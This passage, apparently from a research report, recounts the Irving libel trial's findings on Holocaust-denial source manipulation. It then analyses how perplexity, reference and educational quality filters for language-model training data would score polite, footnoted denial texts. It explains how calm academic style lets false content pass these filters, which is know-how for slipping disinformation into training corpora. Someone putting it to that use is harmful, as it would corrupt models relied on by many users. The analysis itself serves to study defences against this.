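Gray sets out why Evans rejected this reading. The word *Transport* is singular (the plural would be *Transporte*), so the note concerns one train, and *aus Berlin* means that it carried Jews from Berlin. Nothing in the note indicates that the order came from Hitler, and Himmler's appointment diary suggests that the two men met only later, for lunch. Irving agreed that he had no evidence of an earlier meeting but thought they had probably spoken by telephone that morning. There is no evidence of that either. If anything, the note counts against his thesis, because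 Himmler would have had little reason to forbid the killing of one trainload unless killing was a real possibility.

Irving accepted from about the mid-1980s that the note referred to a single train. The 1991 edition of *Hitler's War* still contained the old claim; he said this was because it had gone to press years earlier. In May 1998 he conceded on his website that he had been wrong about Hitler's part in the call. In August he posted another document asserting that Hitler had given the order after all.

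A second entry in the log records a call Himmler made to an SS general on 1 December. Irving wrote that Himmler said Jews were to "stay where they are", out of harm's way. The entry reads *Verwaltungsführer der SS haben zu bleiben*, "administrative leaders of the SS have to stay". Irving had read *haben* ("have") as *Juden* ("Jews"). He admitted the misreading, and agreed in court that the sentence would make no sense with "Jews" in it.

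The defence did not believe that this was an honest mistake. Evans pointed to other words in Himmler's handwriting on the same document, and argued that Irving should have realised from the missing full stop after "SS" that the sentence continued. He considered the misreading itself less damaging than how well it fitted Irving's wish to present Hitler as a friend of the Jews. Someone who had only the book would have seen a precise date and a reference to a real document, with nothing to suggest a problem.

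### What Irving left out

Some of Irving's quotations were accurate but incomplete. In *Goebbels*, he blamed the killing of Berlin Jews in Riga on an article Goebbels had published, citing Dieter Wisliceny, an aide to Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised deportations. Wisliceny had mentioned the article, but Irving left out his statement that he was convinced Hitler ordered the "biological annihilation" of European Jews in this period.

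Irving replied that Wisliceny was speculating, that he made the statement in 1946 while facing execution, and that he was too junior to know. These would be fair reasons to distrust a witness, but they apply equally to the part of Wisliceny's account that Irving used.

Irving's account of the aftermath of Kristallnacht has a similar gap. He wrote that Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess had ordered the Gestapo and the Nazi party's courts to find the culprits and hand them over to public prosecutors. The order he cited, from December 1938, limited such referrals to crimes with "personal and base motives". The party court reported that it investigated only sixteen cases and passed two of them to the criminal courts, both for sexual offences against Jewish women, which the Nazis prosecuted as "racial defilement". The other fourteen, which included allegations that the suspects had murdered 21 Jews,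 ended in trivial punishments. Irving said at the libel trial that he had lacked the space to say how many people had gone free.

### The Dresden death toll

British and American bombers destroyed much of Dresden in February 1945. In *The Destruction of Dresden* (1963), Irving put the dead at 135,000. He later promoted a figure of 202,040 from TB-47, supposedly a copy of a police order of the day from March 1945. TB-47 was a forgery. The genuine order, which surfaced later, listed 20,204 dead, so someone had added a zero.

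Emory's Holocaust Denial on Trial puts the accepted death toll for the bombing of Dresden at 25,000 to 35,000. A commission of historians appointed by the city examined burial, registry and archaeological evidence and concluded in 2010 that at most 25,000 people had died. Irving's exaggeration of the toll matters to Holocaust denial because he compared his inflated number for Dresden with his very low one for Auschwitz, as if the Allies had committed the greater crime.

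Irving also overstated the authority of one of his witnesses. According to Wikipedia's *David Irving*, which summarises Evans's evidence, Irving described a urologist as the city's deputy chief medical officer. The urologist complained that Irving had misidentified him, and that he had only passed on rumours about the number of dead.

In a letter to Times Higher Education, Irving denied having fabricated a death toll. He said that the 1963 figure came from Hans Voigt, the official responsible for counting the dead, and that he had since found a decoded German message of 24 March 1945 listing 80,000 to 100,000 people as missing. Voigt gave him no supporting documents. The number of missing is a poor guide to the number of dead because the city was full of refugees, many of whom fled after the raid. The genuine police order, dated two days before the message, gave an expected final death toll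 of about 25,000. By the time of the letter, Irving had lowered his own estimate to between 50,000 and 100,000.

By then, other writers had long since repeated Irving's first figure of 135,000 deaths. Hans Blix, the Swedish lawyer who later led United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq, took it from Irving's book for an article on the law of bombing. According to *Firestorm*, a book on the raid, Blix used it to argue that more people had died in Dresden than in the atomic attacks on Japan. His legal argument was legitimate and he cited a published history, so a reader who checked his footnote would have found the same number.

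### The judgment

Evans told the court that Irving had no right to call himself a historian. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, Evans said he had been unprepared for the "sheer depth of duplicity" in Irving's use of sources, and that Irving relied on readers who lacked the time or knowledge to check them.

Gray ruled for the defendants on 11 April 2000 in a 335-page judgment. He stressed that his task was to assess how Irving had treated the evidence, and that it was for historians to decide what had happened under the Nazis. He found most of the defence's criticisms of Irving's historical work justified. He concluded that Irving had, for ideological reasons, "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence". He also found that Irving was an active Holocaust denier, an antisemite and a racist.

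The defendants failed to prove some of the book's claims, including what Lipstadt had written about Irving's handling of the Goebbels diaries in a Moscow archive. Gray held that this failure made no material difference, given how serious the proved claims were.

The evidence on Auschwitz came mainly from Robert Jan van Pelt, the architectural historian whose estimates Green used in his calculations. His report covered the design of the crematoria, a wartime account by two escaped prisoners, and the chemistry of Zyklon B, according to the Irving Trial Archive's *Expert reports for the defence*. Van Pelt argued that these and other kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion. Under cross-examination, Irving accepted most of the criticisms of Leuchter's report and agreed that it was fundamentally flawed.

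Witnesses had described the SS dropping the poison through openings in the roof of the gas chamber in Crematorium II. Irving then relied instead on the claim that the ruins contained no such holes. The broken concrete was hard to interpret, and Gray decided that an apparent lack of holes fell far short of outweighing the other evidence. In a 2004 study of the ruins, Daniel Keren, Jamie McCarthy and Harry Mazal identified three of the four openings.

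Gray accepted that some of Irving's points about particular documents and witnesses had merit. But he agreed that the evidence as a whole converged, and found that no fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt that the Nazis gassed hundreds of thousands of Jews at Auschwitz. He also found that the mass shootings in the east were systematic, and that Hitler knew of them and approved.

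The Court of Appeal refused Irving permission to appeal in July 2001. He faced a £2 million bill for the defence's costs, according to The Independent's *Racist. Anti-Semite. Holocaust denier. How history will judge David Irving*. That sum covered far more than historical research, but it gives some idea of how expensive it was to establish in court that one author's footnotes were unreliable.

### Features of the genre

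The table lists features that recur in the journal, in Irving's books and in the reports by Leuchter and Rudolf. The last column matters for filtering because a model that scores a page from its text alone can't check the archival sources cited in the footnotes. A few features are intermediate cases, which a knowledgeable reader may notice in the text but would need outside information to confirm.

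| Feature | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, formal register | The journal's avoidance of open slurs | Text alone |
| Footnotes and other citations | Dozens of references in Mattogno's paper | Text alone, though their accuracy does not |
| Technical terms, units and measurements | Leuchter's cyanide readings | Text alone |
| Academic format | The journal's name, numbered issues and editorial board | Text alone, if the page includes these details |
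| Overreading a source | One train from Berlin becomes an order covering all Jews | Partly in the text, if the author reproduces the source |
| Double standards of evidence | Irving trusts Wisliceny on Goebbels but not on Hitler | Usually only on comparison with outside sources |
| Circular citation | Irving, Weckert and the Institute | The names show in the text, but their connections do not |
| Misquotation or misreading | *Haben* read as *Juden* | Only on comparison with outside sources |
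| Omission | Wisliceny's statement about Hitler's order | Only on comparison with outside sources |
| Forged evidence | The extra zero in TB-47 | Only on comparison with outside sources |
| Invented authority | The urologist's false title, Rudolf's made-up experts | Only on comparison with outside sources |

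## Perplexity filters: scoring a page by its likeness to Wikipedia

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and filters treat a low score as a sign of quality. Most perplexity filters use a model trained on Wikipedia. With such a model, the formal prose of pseudo-scholarly text lowers its perplexity, while its footnotes and technical terms raise it.

### The CCNet method

In *CCNet* (2019), Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues at Facebook described the version that many later developers adopted. They took a February 2019 Common Crawl release, deleted repeated paragraphs, which made up 70 percent of the text, and sorted the pages by language. They then scored the pages using small models, each trained on Wikipedia in one of 48 languages.

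Each is a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from the four words before it by counting how often such sequences occur in Wikipedia. When a sequence never occurs there, the model uses shorter ones, so no word gets a probability of zero. With only four words of context, it cannot compare a claim with evidence in the next paragraph.

Wenzek and colleagues then ranked the pages in each language by perplexity and split the list into three equal parts called head, middle and tail, with the lowest-perplexity pages in the head. As with other relative cutoffs, a competently written essay is ranked against keyword lists and comment threads.

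News reports and other well-written text mostly landed in the head. The tail held keyword lists, but also good text whose vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums. The team thought some of this could be useful, so they didn't filter out any text based on its score and left that choice to the corpus's users.

The ranking does track something useful. The team trained simple numerical representations of English words on each band and tested them on word analogies. Those trained on the head scored 77.9, the middle 74.2 and the tail 62.0. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) cites a later comparison in which selecting text by perplexity worked better than more complicated techniques.

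### Working out a score

The formula for a text of *N* words is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(word given context))

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means the model did about as well as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words each time.

If the four words of a text have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.05, their natural logarithms add up to −8.29. The average is −2.07 per word, so the perplexity is exp(2.07), or about 8. If a rare archive reference with a probability of 0.0001 replaces the third word, the average falls to −4.03 and the perplexity rises to about 56, which is seven times worse.

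The effect is much weaker in a longer passage. If 100 words follow the same pattern of probabilities as the first example, the perplexity is again 8. One archive reference raises it only to 8.6, and ten raise it to about 17. What counts is therefore how densely a writer packs the page with such items. (Real models work with fragments of words, so a single reference may count as several improbable items.)

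### A mixed prediction for denial texts

A calm essay about the Second World War, written in complete sentences and without reference notes, should score well on a perplexity filter. Its grammar resembles Wikipedia's, and so does much of its vocabulary, since Wikipedia covers the war at length. Many articles in the *Journal of Historical Review* avoided open slurs, which would probably improve their scores.

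The score for Leuchter's report is harder to predict, because the report mixes ordinary sentences with sample numbers, chemical terms and measurements. Irving's notes are full of German names and archive references. Texts that first circulated in print may also contain scanning errors, and a misread letter can turn a common word into one that never occurs in Wikipedia. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the rarest word fragments in a large English corpus were mostly stray symbols, garbled characters and scraps of other languages.

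Accurate scholarship has the same features. Green's statement on the chemistry of the gas chambers contains many names of compounds and figures for concentrations, and Evans's report on Irving quotes German documents. A threshold strict enough to exclude Leuchter's report for its chemistry would probably exclude Green's statement too. A smoothly written denial essay without footnotes could score better than either.

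A statement's truth makes very little difference to its score. "The fire destroyed the cathedral" and "The fire never destroyed the cathedral" differ by one common word. One publicly available program for running these models turns every digit into a zero before scoring, so changing 1941 to 1943, or 25,000 deaths to 95,000, leaves the perplexity unchanged.

There is some direct evidence that a polite style can get poor content past a filter. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, trained a small model on academic papers and textbooks and found that it failed to catch an advertisement for online roulette. They attributed this to the polite style advertisers usually use. They give an example but do not report how often this happened. A denial essay in academic prose would presumably score better on such a model than a casino advertisement does.

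Some versions of the filter also drop text that is too predictable. Seo and colleagues describe one that discards the pages whose perplexity is farthest from the median in either direction. *SynthCoder* (2025), a code-completion project, drops the highest and lowest 5 percent of examples, and justifies the low cut by treating very predictable examples as things the model already knows. An ordinary denial essay is unlikely to be extreme enough for either cut to remove it.

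### Comparing two models

A related method uses the difference between two models' losses. A model's loss on a text is the logarithm of its perplexity. Developers train one model on text they want more of and another on general web text, and then score each document *d*:

score(*d*) = loss of chosen-text model on *d* − loss of general model on *d*

A low score means that the document is more like the chosen text than like the web at large. *Data Selection with Cluster-Based Language Difference Models and Cynical Selection* (2019) gives this formula and credits it to Moore and Lewis, after whom the method is named.

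The subtraction changes the prediction for footnoted text. Take the four words with the archive reference again, and add invented probabilities from a general web model:

| Word | Chosen-text model | General web model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Archive reference | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The losses are 4.03 and 4.38, so the score is −0.35. Replacing the reference with an ordinary word that has a probability of 0.25 in both models lowers the losses to 2.07 and 2.42, but the score is still −0.35. The reference no longer worsens the score because it is equally improbable in both models. If the chosen texts are academic papers, archive references may even be more probable in the first model than in the second, which would improve the score.

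*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) recommends the two-model method for finding text on a particular subject, because a single model tends to favour the most common phrases in the chosen text. Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, points out that the method places every sentence on a single scale from the chosen text to the general text. That scale cannot represent a text that has the style of the chosen set but false content. The method also doesn't determine how much text to keep, so developers have to try different thresholds and build a system with each.

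Kim and colleagues tried a variation in which the second model learns from bad text, namely tweets and spam. They tested it on 211 million pages, keeping the 30 percent with the best scores and counting how many of the pages that another classifier rated educational were kept. A Wikipedia model alone kept 55 percent of those educational pages, a model trained on papers and textbooks kept 71 percent, and that model combined with the bad-text model kept 82 percent. These figures measure agreement with another filter, which is a fairly weak test of quality.

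Adding hate speech and profanity to the bad model's training text made the results slightly worse. Kim and colleagues think this is because such language differs too much from ordinary web pages. Even the better version would do little to filter out polite denial, because an academic-sounding essay is hard for a model trained on tweets and spam to predict, and this method treats that as a sign of quality.

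Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, reversed this approach by training a model only on pages tagged as adult or harmful and flagging new pages that it predicted well. It did almost perfectly on their test set. They then tried it on two files from OSCAR, a corpus made from Common Crawl. It caught all 28 pages already tagged as harmful in a file that had supplied some of the training text, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had not. The team suspected that the two files contained harmful pages of kinds that were too different.

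Someone could train a similar model on denial literature, but it would probably have the same trouble with authors outside the training set. It might also flag historians who quote deniers at length to refute them.

### What one study found in the bands

The closest thing to a measurement is an older study of hate speech and sexual content, *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021). Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1 percent of the files in a Common Crawl release from late 2020 and kept 5,835,339 pages after filtering by language. They scored the pages with the CCNet method and divided them into three equal bands. They looked for sexual content by counting words and phrases from a list, and for hate speech with another list and two trained detectors, HateSonar and DELIMIT.

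They published the share of pages flagged in the whole sample and in the top and bottom bands:

| Pages flagged for | Whole sample | High-quality band | Low-quality band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more sexual terms | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% |
| 3 or more sexual terms | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| 10 or more sexual terms | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |
| 1 or more hate terms | 17.78% | 18.95% | 17.19% |
| 3 or more hate terms | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% |
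| 10 or more hate terms | 1.16% | 1.17% | 1.70% |
| Hate speech (HateSonar) | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% |
| Hate speech (DELIMIT) | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% |

The filter worked quite well against pornography. Since the bands are equal in size, the figures imply that about 90 percent of the pages with ten or more sexual terms were in the low-quality band. Such pages are often mostly lists of search terms, which a model trained on Wikipedia predicts badly.

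Hate speech was spread much more evenly between the two bands. On three of the five measures, it was a third to a half more common in the low-quality band. DELIMIT flagged almost the same share of pages in both, and pages with at least one hate term were slightly more common in the high-quality band. A developer who kept only the high-quality band would still have kept plenty of hate speech.

The study did not look for denial texts, so it does not show whether they would pass too. The word list mostly picked up racial slurs, which a polite denial essay leaves out and a history of antisemitism may quote. The list was also crude. Nearly 18 percent of all pages contained at least one listed term, and Luccioni and Viviano disregarded pages with fewer than three such terms in their main estimate because of false alarms.

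The trained detectors have a related weakness, because they learned from posts on Twitter, Reddit and web forums, which read quite differently from a journal article with footnotes. Many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, which are closer to Holocaust denial, but Luccioni and Viviano do not report how many there were or which bands they fell in.

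The results show that a low perplexity score is poor evidence that a page is free of hateful content, but they don't establish how a heavily footnoted text without slurs would score.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

For large English corpora, developers have mostly switched to trained classifiers. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes this shift as gradual. Perplexity filters remain attractive where money is short, because a 5-gram model runs on ordinary processors. Larger models lose that advantage, and Seo and colleagues needed 216 hours of graphics-processor time to filter 6 billion tokens with a small neural network.

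Researchers also still use the two-model method in specialised work. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) tests it as one of three ways to choose training examples for software that checks regulatory compliance.

Developers who use single-model filters often have to adjust them by hand. *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity texts, used a model trained on English Wikipedia and chose a threshold after inspecting each source. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a corpus of machine-written text in Indian languages, scored a sample of clean, high-quality writing and set each language's cutoff at the 80th percentile, so a fifth of the good sample would fail. It then raised the cutoff for languages where the filter was flagging good texts.

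For general web text, these filters still matter most in other European languages. *Polish ModernBERT* (2026), a model for analysing Polish, was trained on documents that had passed both a small quality classifier and a perplexity threshold. In *EuroLLM-9B*, Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) applied perplexity filtering to German, French, Spanish and Italian pages from RedPajama-V2, a corpus that Together AI sorts into CCNet's head, middle and tail. For most other languages, they used a pipeline based on CCNet.

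Their larger successor, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), keeps this arrangement, so a denial text in German would have to pass a perplexity filter to enter its training data, but one in English would not, because the developers selected English web pages with educational classifiers.

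## Reference classifiers: scoring a page by its likeness to chosen good texts

A reference classifier scores pages by their likeness to a chosen set of good texts. OpenAI used one in 2020 to filter the training data for its language model GPT-3, and the DCLM project published a widely copied version in 2024. When researchers rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on news articles, reliable and unreliable outlets got almost the same scores.

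### How GPT-3's filter worked

OpenAI described the filter in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The raw material was 45 terabytes of compressed Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019. The good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The other examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. Nobody labelled any page true or false, so a denial essay among the unfiltered pages would have counted as an ordinary web page.

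The classifier worked by counting words. It assigned every word to one of a fixed number of slots, counted how often each slot came up on a page, and multiplied each count by a weight learned from the examples. With *b* for a constant, *c* for a slot's count and *w* for its weight, the score is:

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σ *c* × *w*)))

Words that are more common in the good texts tend to get positive weights, and words that are more common on ordinary pages tend to get negative ones. Word order makes no difference. Suppose the sum for a page is 2.2, which gives a score of 0.90, and the word "never" has a weight of −0.1. Inserting "never" to reverse the page's main claim lowers the sum to 2.1 and the score to 0.89.

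Small weights add up over a long page. If the constant is zero and the average weight per word is 0.02, a page of 50 words scores 0.73 and a page of 200 words scores 0.98.

Footnotes probably affect a reference classifier's score less than a perplexity filter's. The classifier can learn almost nothing from an archive reference that rarely occurs in either collection, so the reference's weight should be close to zero unless it shares a slot with a common word. The German names and file numbers in Irving's notes, which could raise a page's perplexity considerably, would barely change this score.

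### The random keeping rule

OpenAI did not set a fixed threshold. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 − *s*. OpenAI set the distribution's parameter, α, to 9. The chance of drawing a number greater than *x* is then (1 + *x*)^−9, and putting 1 − *s* in place of *x* gives:

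chance of keeping a page = (2 − *s*)^−9

For a score of 0.9 this is 1.1^−9, or about 42 percent.

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0 | 0.2% |

The researchers wanted mostly high-scoring pages, but also a few that looked unlike the good examples. Filtering and removing duplicates left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 percent of the original.

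The training schedule further reduced the influence of these pages. GPT-3's training covered 44 percent of the filtered Common Crawl text and went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. A false essay with a score of 0.9 would therefore have appeared in training 0.42 × 0.44 ≈ 0.19 times on average, about one eighteenth as often as a Wikipedia article. Even so, the filtered web pages made up 60 percent of the training mix.

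Other developers reused the rule with different settings. The developers of *The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, set α to 3 to get the amount of text they needed. This kept 23.9 percent of pages, whereas a setting of 9 would have kept 6 percent. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) compared settings from 1 to 8 by training a model on 40 gigabytes of text filtered at each setting. According to a summary in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), aggressive filtering made the models worse at the test tasks.

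### The DataComp-LM classifier

DCLM, short for DataComp for Language Models, lets researchers filter the same pool of web text in different ways, train identical models on the results and compare them. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used it to test seven ways of selecting text, scoring each model by its average result on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

A model trained on text filtered only by simple rules and stripped of duplicates scored 27.5. Adding perplexity filtering raised the score to 29.0, while adding a reference classifier built with the program fastText instead raised it to 30.2, the best result. Choosing pages by how other sites linked to them lowered the score from 27.5 to 26.1.

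The fastText program represents each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, as a list of numbers. It averages these lists over the page and computes a score from the average. Word pairs let it distinguish "never happened" from "happened", but it can't check which is correct. A page's length should matter less than it did in GPT-3's filter, which added rather than averaged.

Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were a random sample of web pages that had already passed the simple rules. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from highly rated posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. They then kept the top-scoring 10 percent of pages.

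They also tried other sets of good examples, this time with larger models:

| Good examples | Average result, top 10% of pages kept |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

With the winning set, looser thresholds gave slightly lower scores, 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 38.7 for the top 20 percent. The harm from strict filtering in the 2021 experiment may therefore have been partly due to its choice of good examples.

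Selecting pages for their likeness to Wikipedia gave one of the weaker results, even though Wikipedia is probably the most carefully checked source in the table. Developers who go by test scores have a good reason to choose examples that explain things clearly, even if nobody has checked the explanations. Li and colleagues also found that people's judgments of quality were of limited use for picking training text.

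This choice may lower the scores of some denial literature. A report with numbered sections and chemical tables resembles an encyclopedia entry more than a forum explanation, so Leuchter's report could score lower on DCLM's classifier than on GPT-3's. The Kraków study that refuted it could score lower for the same reason.

### Use in newer corpora

Li and colleagues list three newer projects that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods: Nemotron-CC, WebOrganizer and OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) say that classifiers of this kind are used to train most state-of-the-art models. But their example pipelines date from 2020 to 2024, and many developers no longer disclose how they filter their data.

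Some developers have used the same method to select a different kind of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a fastText classifier trained to recognise the pages closest to the questions in standard tests. The developers again kept the top 10 percent of the text.

Other developers use no reference set. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, trained a classifier on machine-generated ratings that labelled pages as low, medium or high quality. For French pages, it combined the classifier's ratings with CCNet's perplexity bands. The classifier reads only the first 512 tokens of a document, a few hundred words, so it rates a long essay by its opening.

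### Which writing scores well

OpenAI released neither GPT-3's filter nor its training data, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the filter from the published description. They trained it on 240 million words of good examples, split equally between Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText, and 240 million words from Common Crawl. The rebuilt classifier picked the right group 91.7 percent of the time on text it had not seen.

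One such classifier scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. It gave 0.001 to a chatty interview with a pupil about to graduate and 0.99 to a report on the American football player Colin Kaepernick's advertising campaign for Nike.

In an analysis of what drove the scores of 10,000 opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points. Each doubling of length raised it by 9 points, as one would expect if the classifier's slight preferences add up over a page.

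Larger schools and schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas also tended to score higher. Each effect was small. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a rise of about one point in a school's average score. Together, the factors analyzed explained only about 14 percent of the differences in scores between schools.

Many articles in the *Journal of Historical Review* are long, impersonal and about politics and war, the same features that raised the scores of the pupils' newspaper articles. School newspapers are very different from denial literature, but there is no obvious reason why a filter that scores by words would treat these features differently in the two.

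Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter's scores with exam marks and a literary prize. In 12,100 essays from an English language exam, the scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (0.12). The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate products' quality scored 67 points higher than essays on whether students should specialise. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than a collection of self-published novels.

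### Reliable and unreliable news

In the most relevant comparison, Gururangan and colleagues tested the rebuilt filter on news articles. They scored 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reliability by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085).

A result like this can simply mean that a study was too small, but here the samples were large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which they used, measures the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions of scores. That gap is also the largest difference in pass rate that any threshold could produce. For groups of *n* and *m* articles it is approximately:

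gap = √(½ × ln(2 ÷ *p*) × (1/*n* + 1/*m*))

With 9,900 and 7,700 articles and a *p* of 0.085, the gap is 0.019. So if the test covered all the articles, the two groups' pass rates would have differed by at most about 2 percentage points at any threshold. The same limit applies to GPT-3's random rule.

Gururangan and colleagues printed extracts from two high-scoring but unreliable articles, both with COVID-19 disinformation. The first, which scored 0.93, falsely claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death by pressing shops not to sell them food. GPT-3's rule would keep a page with that score 54 percent of the time.

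The second scored 0.98, which gave it an 84 percent chance of being kept. It opened with official figures on the fall in American births in 2020, then denied that the "so-called" pandemic was to blame and alleged that a global elite wanted to kill off much of humanity. COVID-19 was real, and nothing in the birth figures supports a plot. Leuchter's report similarly follows real laboratory readings with a conclusion they cannot support.

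The main weakness of the comparison is that the ratings apply to outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate articles. If only one in five of the 7,700 articles was false and the rest scored like articles from reliable outlets, the test could have missed a difference of up to about 10 points (five times 2) between the pass rate for false articles and the rest. Even then, the filter would be poor at removing falsehoods, since a 10-point drop from a pass rate of 70 percent would still let through 60 percent of false articles.

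The study is also four years old, and it used news to test a rebuilt version of a 2020 filter. The DCLM classifier was trained on different examples, and denial texts that imitate research may not score the way news does.

### Harmful language in the text that remains

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, asked whether quality filters remove harmful language. They reviewed 55 reports on language models to find which filtering methods developers use, then tested seven filters: two lists of offensive words, three toxicity classifiers and two reference classifiers modelled on GPT-3's. One reference classifier used Wikipedia as its good text, and the other used the open copy of WebText. Each was trained on 50,000 good documents and 50,000 ordinary ones, and assigned all their words to only 1,000 slots, so many unrelated words shared a slot.

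They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from the August 2024 Common Crawl release. Because they mainly wanted to know which people the filters remove from the data, they examined only text that named someone with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample had about 128,000 of these mentions.

They then counted how many of the sentences flagged as harmful by a word list or toxicity classifier got past each reference classifier:

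| Good examples | All sentences kept | Flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% or 93.5% |
| Open copy of WebText | 55% | 69.3% |

The paper gives two figures for Wikipedia, 90.5 percent in a table and 93.5 percent in the text. With either figure, flagged sentences were more likely than average to pass the filter. Their share of the text was 6 to 10 percent larger after the Wikipedia filter than before it, and 26 percent larger after the WebText filter.

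Part of this may come from false alarms, since the five most common matches for one of the word lists included "married to" and "slave", which are ordinary terms in biography and history. A classifier trained on Wikipedia ought to keep sentences that contain them. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is not a stand-in for safety, which seems right, but the figures do not show that these filters favour abuse.

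The toxicity classifiers flagged very little. Google's Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a fastText classifier flagged 2,649. None of them removed as much as 1 percent of the mentions of any group of people. They also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful, with profanity-check flagging only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged.

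The sample leaves out much antisemitic writing, because a sentence about Jews in general counts only if it also names an individual. Denial texts often name Hitler and Himmler, so many of their sentences could have qualified. But the calmly worded ones would probably have counted as harmless, whether or not they were true.

### Removing noise

In work first released in October 2025, Nait Saada and colleagues argue that reference classifiers work mainly by discarding web pages that resemble the mass of poor ones. The pages that remain, they say, need not look much like the good examples, though developers usually assume that the classifier finds pages that do.

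The reason lies in what the score measures. Write *g* for how probable a page is among the good texts and *o* for how probable it is among ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of both gives the page this score:

*s* = *g* ÷ (*g* + *o*)

The score depends on the ratio of *g* to *o*, much as in the two-model perplexity method. A hypothetical page with *g* = 8 and *o* = 8, in arbitrary units, scores 0.5 because it is as typical of the web as it is of the good texts. A second page with *g* = 2 and *o* = 0.2 is only a quarter as typical of the good texts, but it scores 0.91 because pages like it are so rare on the web.

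To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on web text filtered with different sets of good examples and at different thresholds. As the filtering got stricter, the models generally answered school science questions better. But for most sets, they got better at predicting the good examples at first and then got worse. For two sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages did. If stricter filtering had brought the training text closer to the good examples, the models should have become steadily better at predicting them.

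They then divided one set of good texts into ten parts by score. As the filter became stricter, the models kept getting better at predicting the top tenth but got much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The classifier had in effect filtered the good texts too, by giving higher scores to those least like ordinary web pages.

This can be an advantage. In another experiment, they took the best-scoring 20 percent of a web corpus as a new, very large set of good texts. A model trained directly on that set reached 50.1 percent accuracy. When they instead used the set as the reference for a second round of filtering and trained on the top 1 percent, accuracy rose to 53.8 percent.

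They also tested whether the score measures quality in a deeper sense. They reasoned that if it did, training on better text should also help a model predict worse text. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling its words, but not when they sorted pages by classifier score. They concluded that the score comes closer to measuring similarity in style or subject.

None of these experiments compared true text with false, and the classifiers used numerical summaries of whole documents, not word counts. But if the explanation also holds for simpler filters, a denial essay could score well without closely matching Wikipedia. It would only need to be a kind of text that makes up a larger share of the good examples than of the web as a whole, which is probably true of most formal essays about history.

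A very strict threshold could still exclude a denial essay, since the essay would have to outscore other pages that also look unlike spam. Choosing more carefully checked texts as the good examples would probably help less than expected, because a denial essay and an accurate history of Auschwitz differ from an advertisement in mostly the same ways.

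## Educational classifiers: scoring a page by its use for teaching

The best-known educational classifier is the one for FineWeb-Edu, a corpus released in June 2024 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The classifier copies a large model's ratings of how useful pages are for teaching. The rating criteria cover a page's subject, coherence, clarity and reading level, but not its accuracy. When two researchers changed only the style of 100,000 web pages, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages' scores rose above the usual threshold.

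### How Hugging Face made FineWeb-Edu

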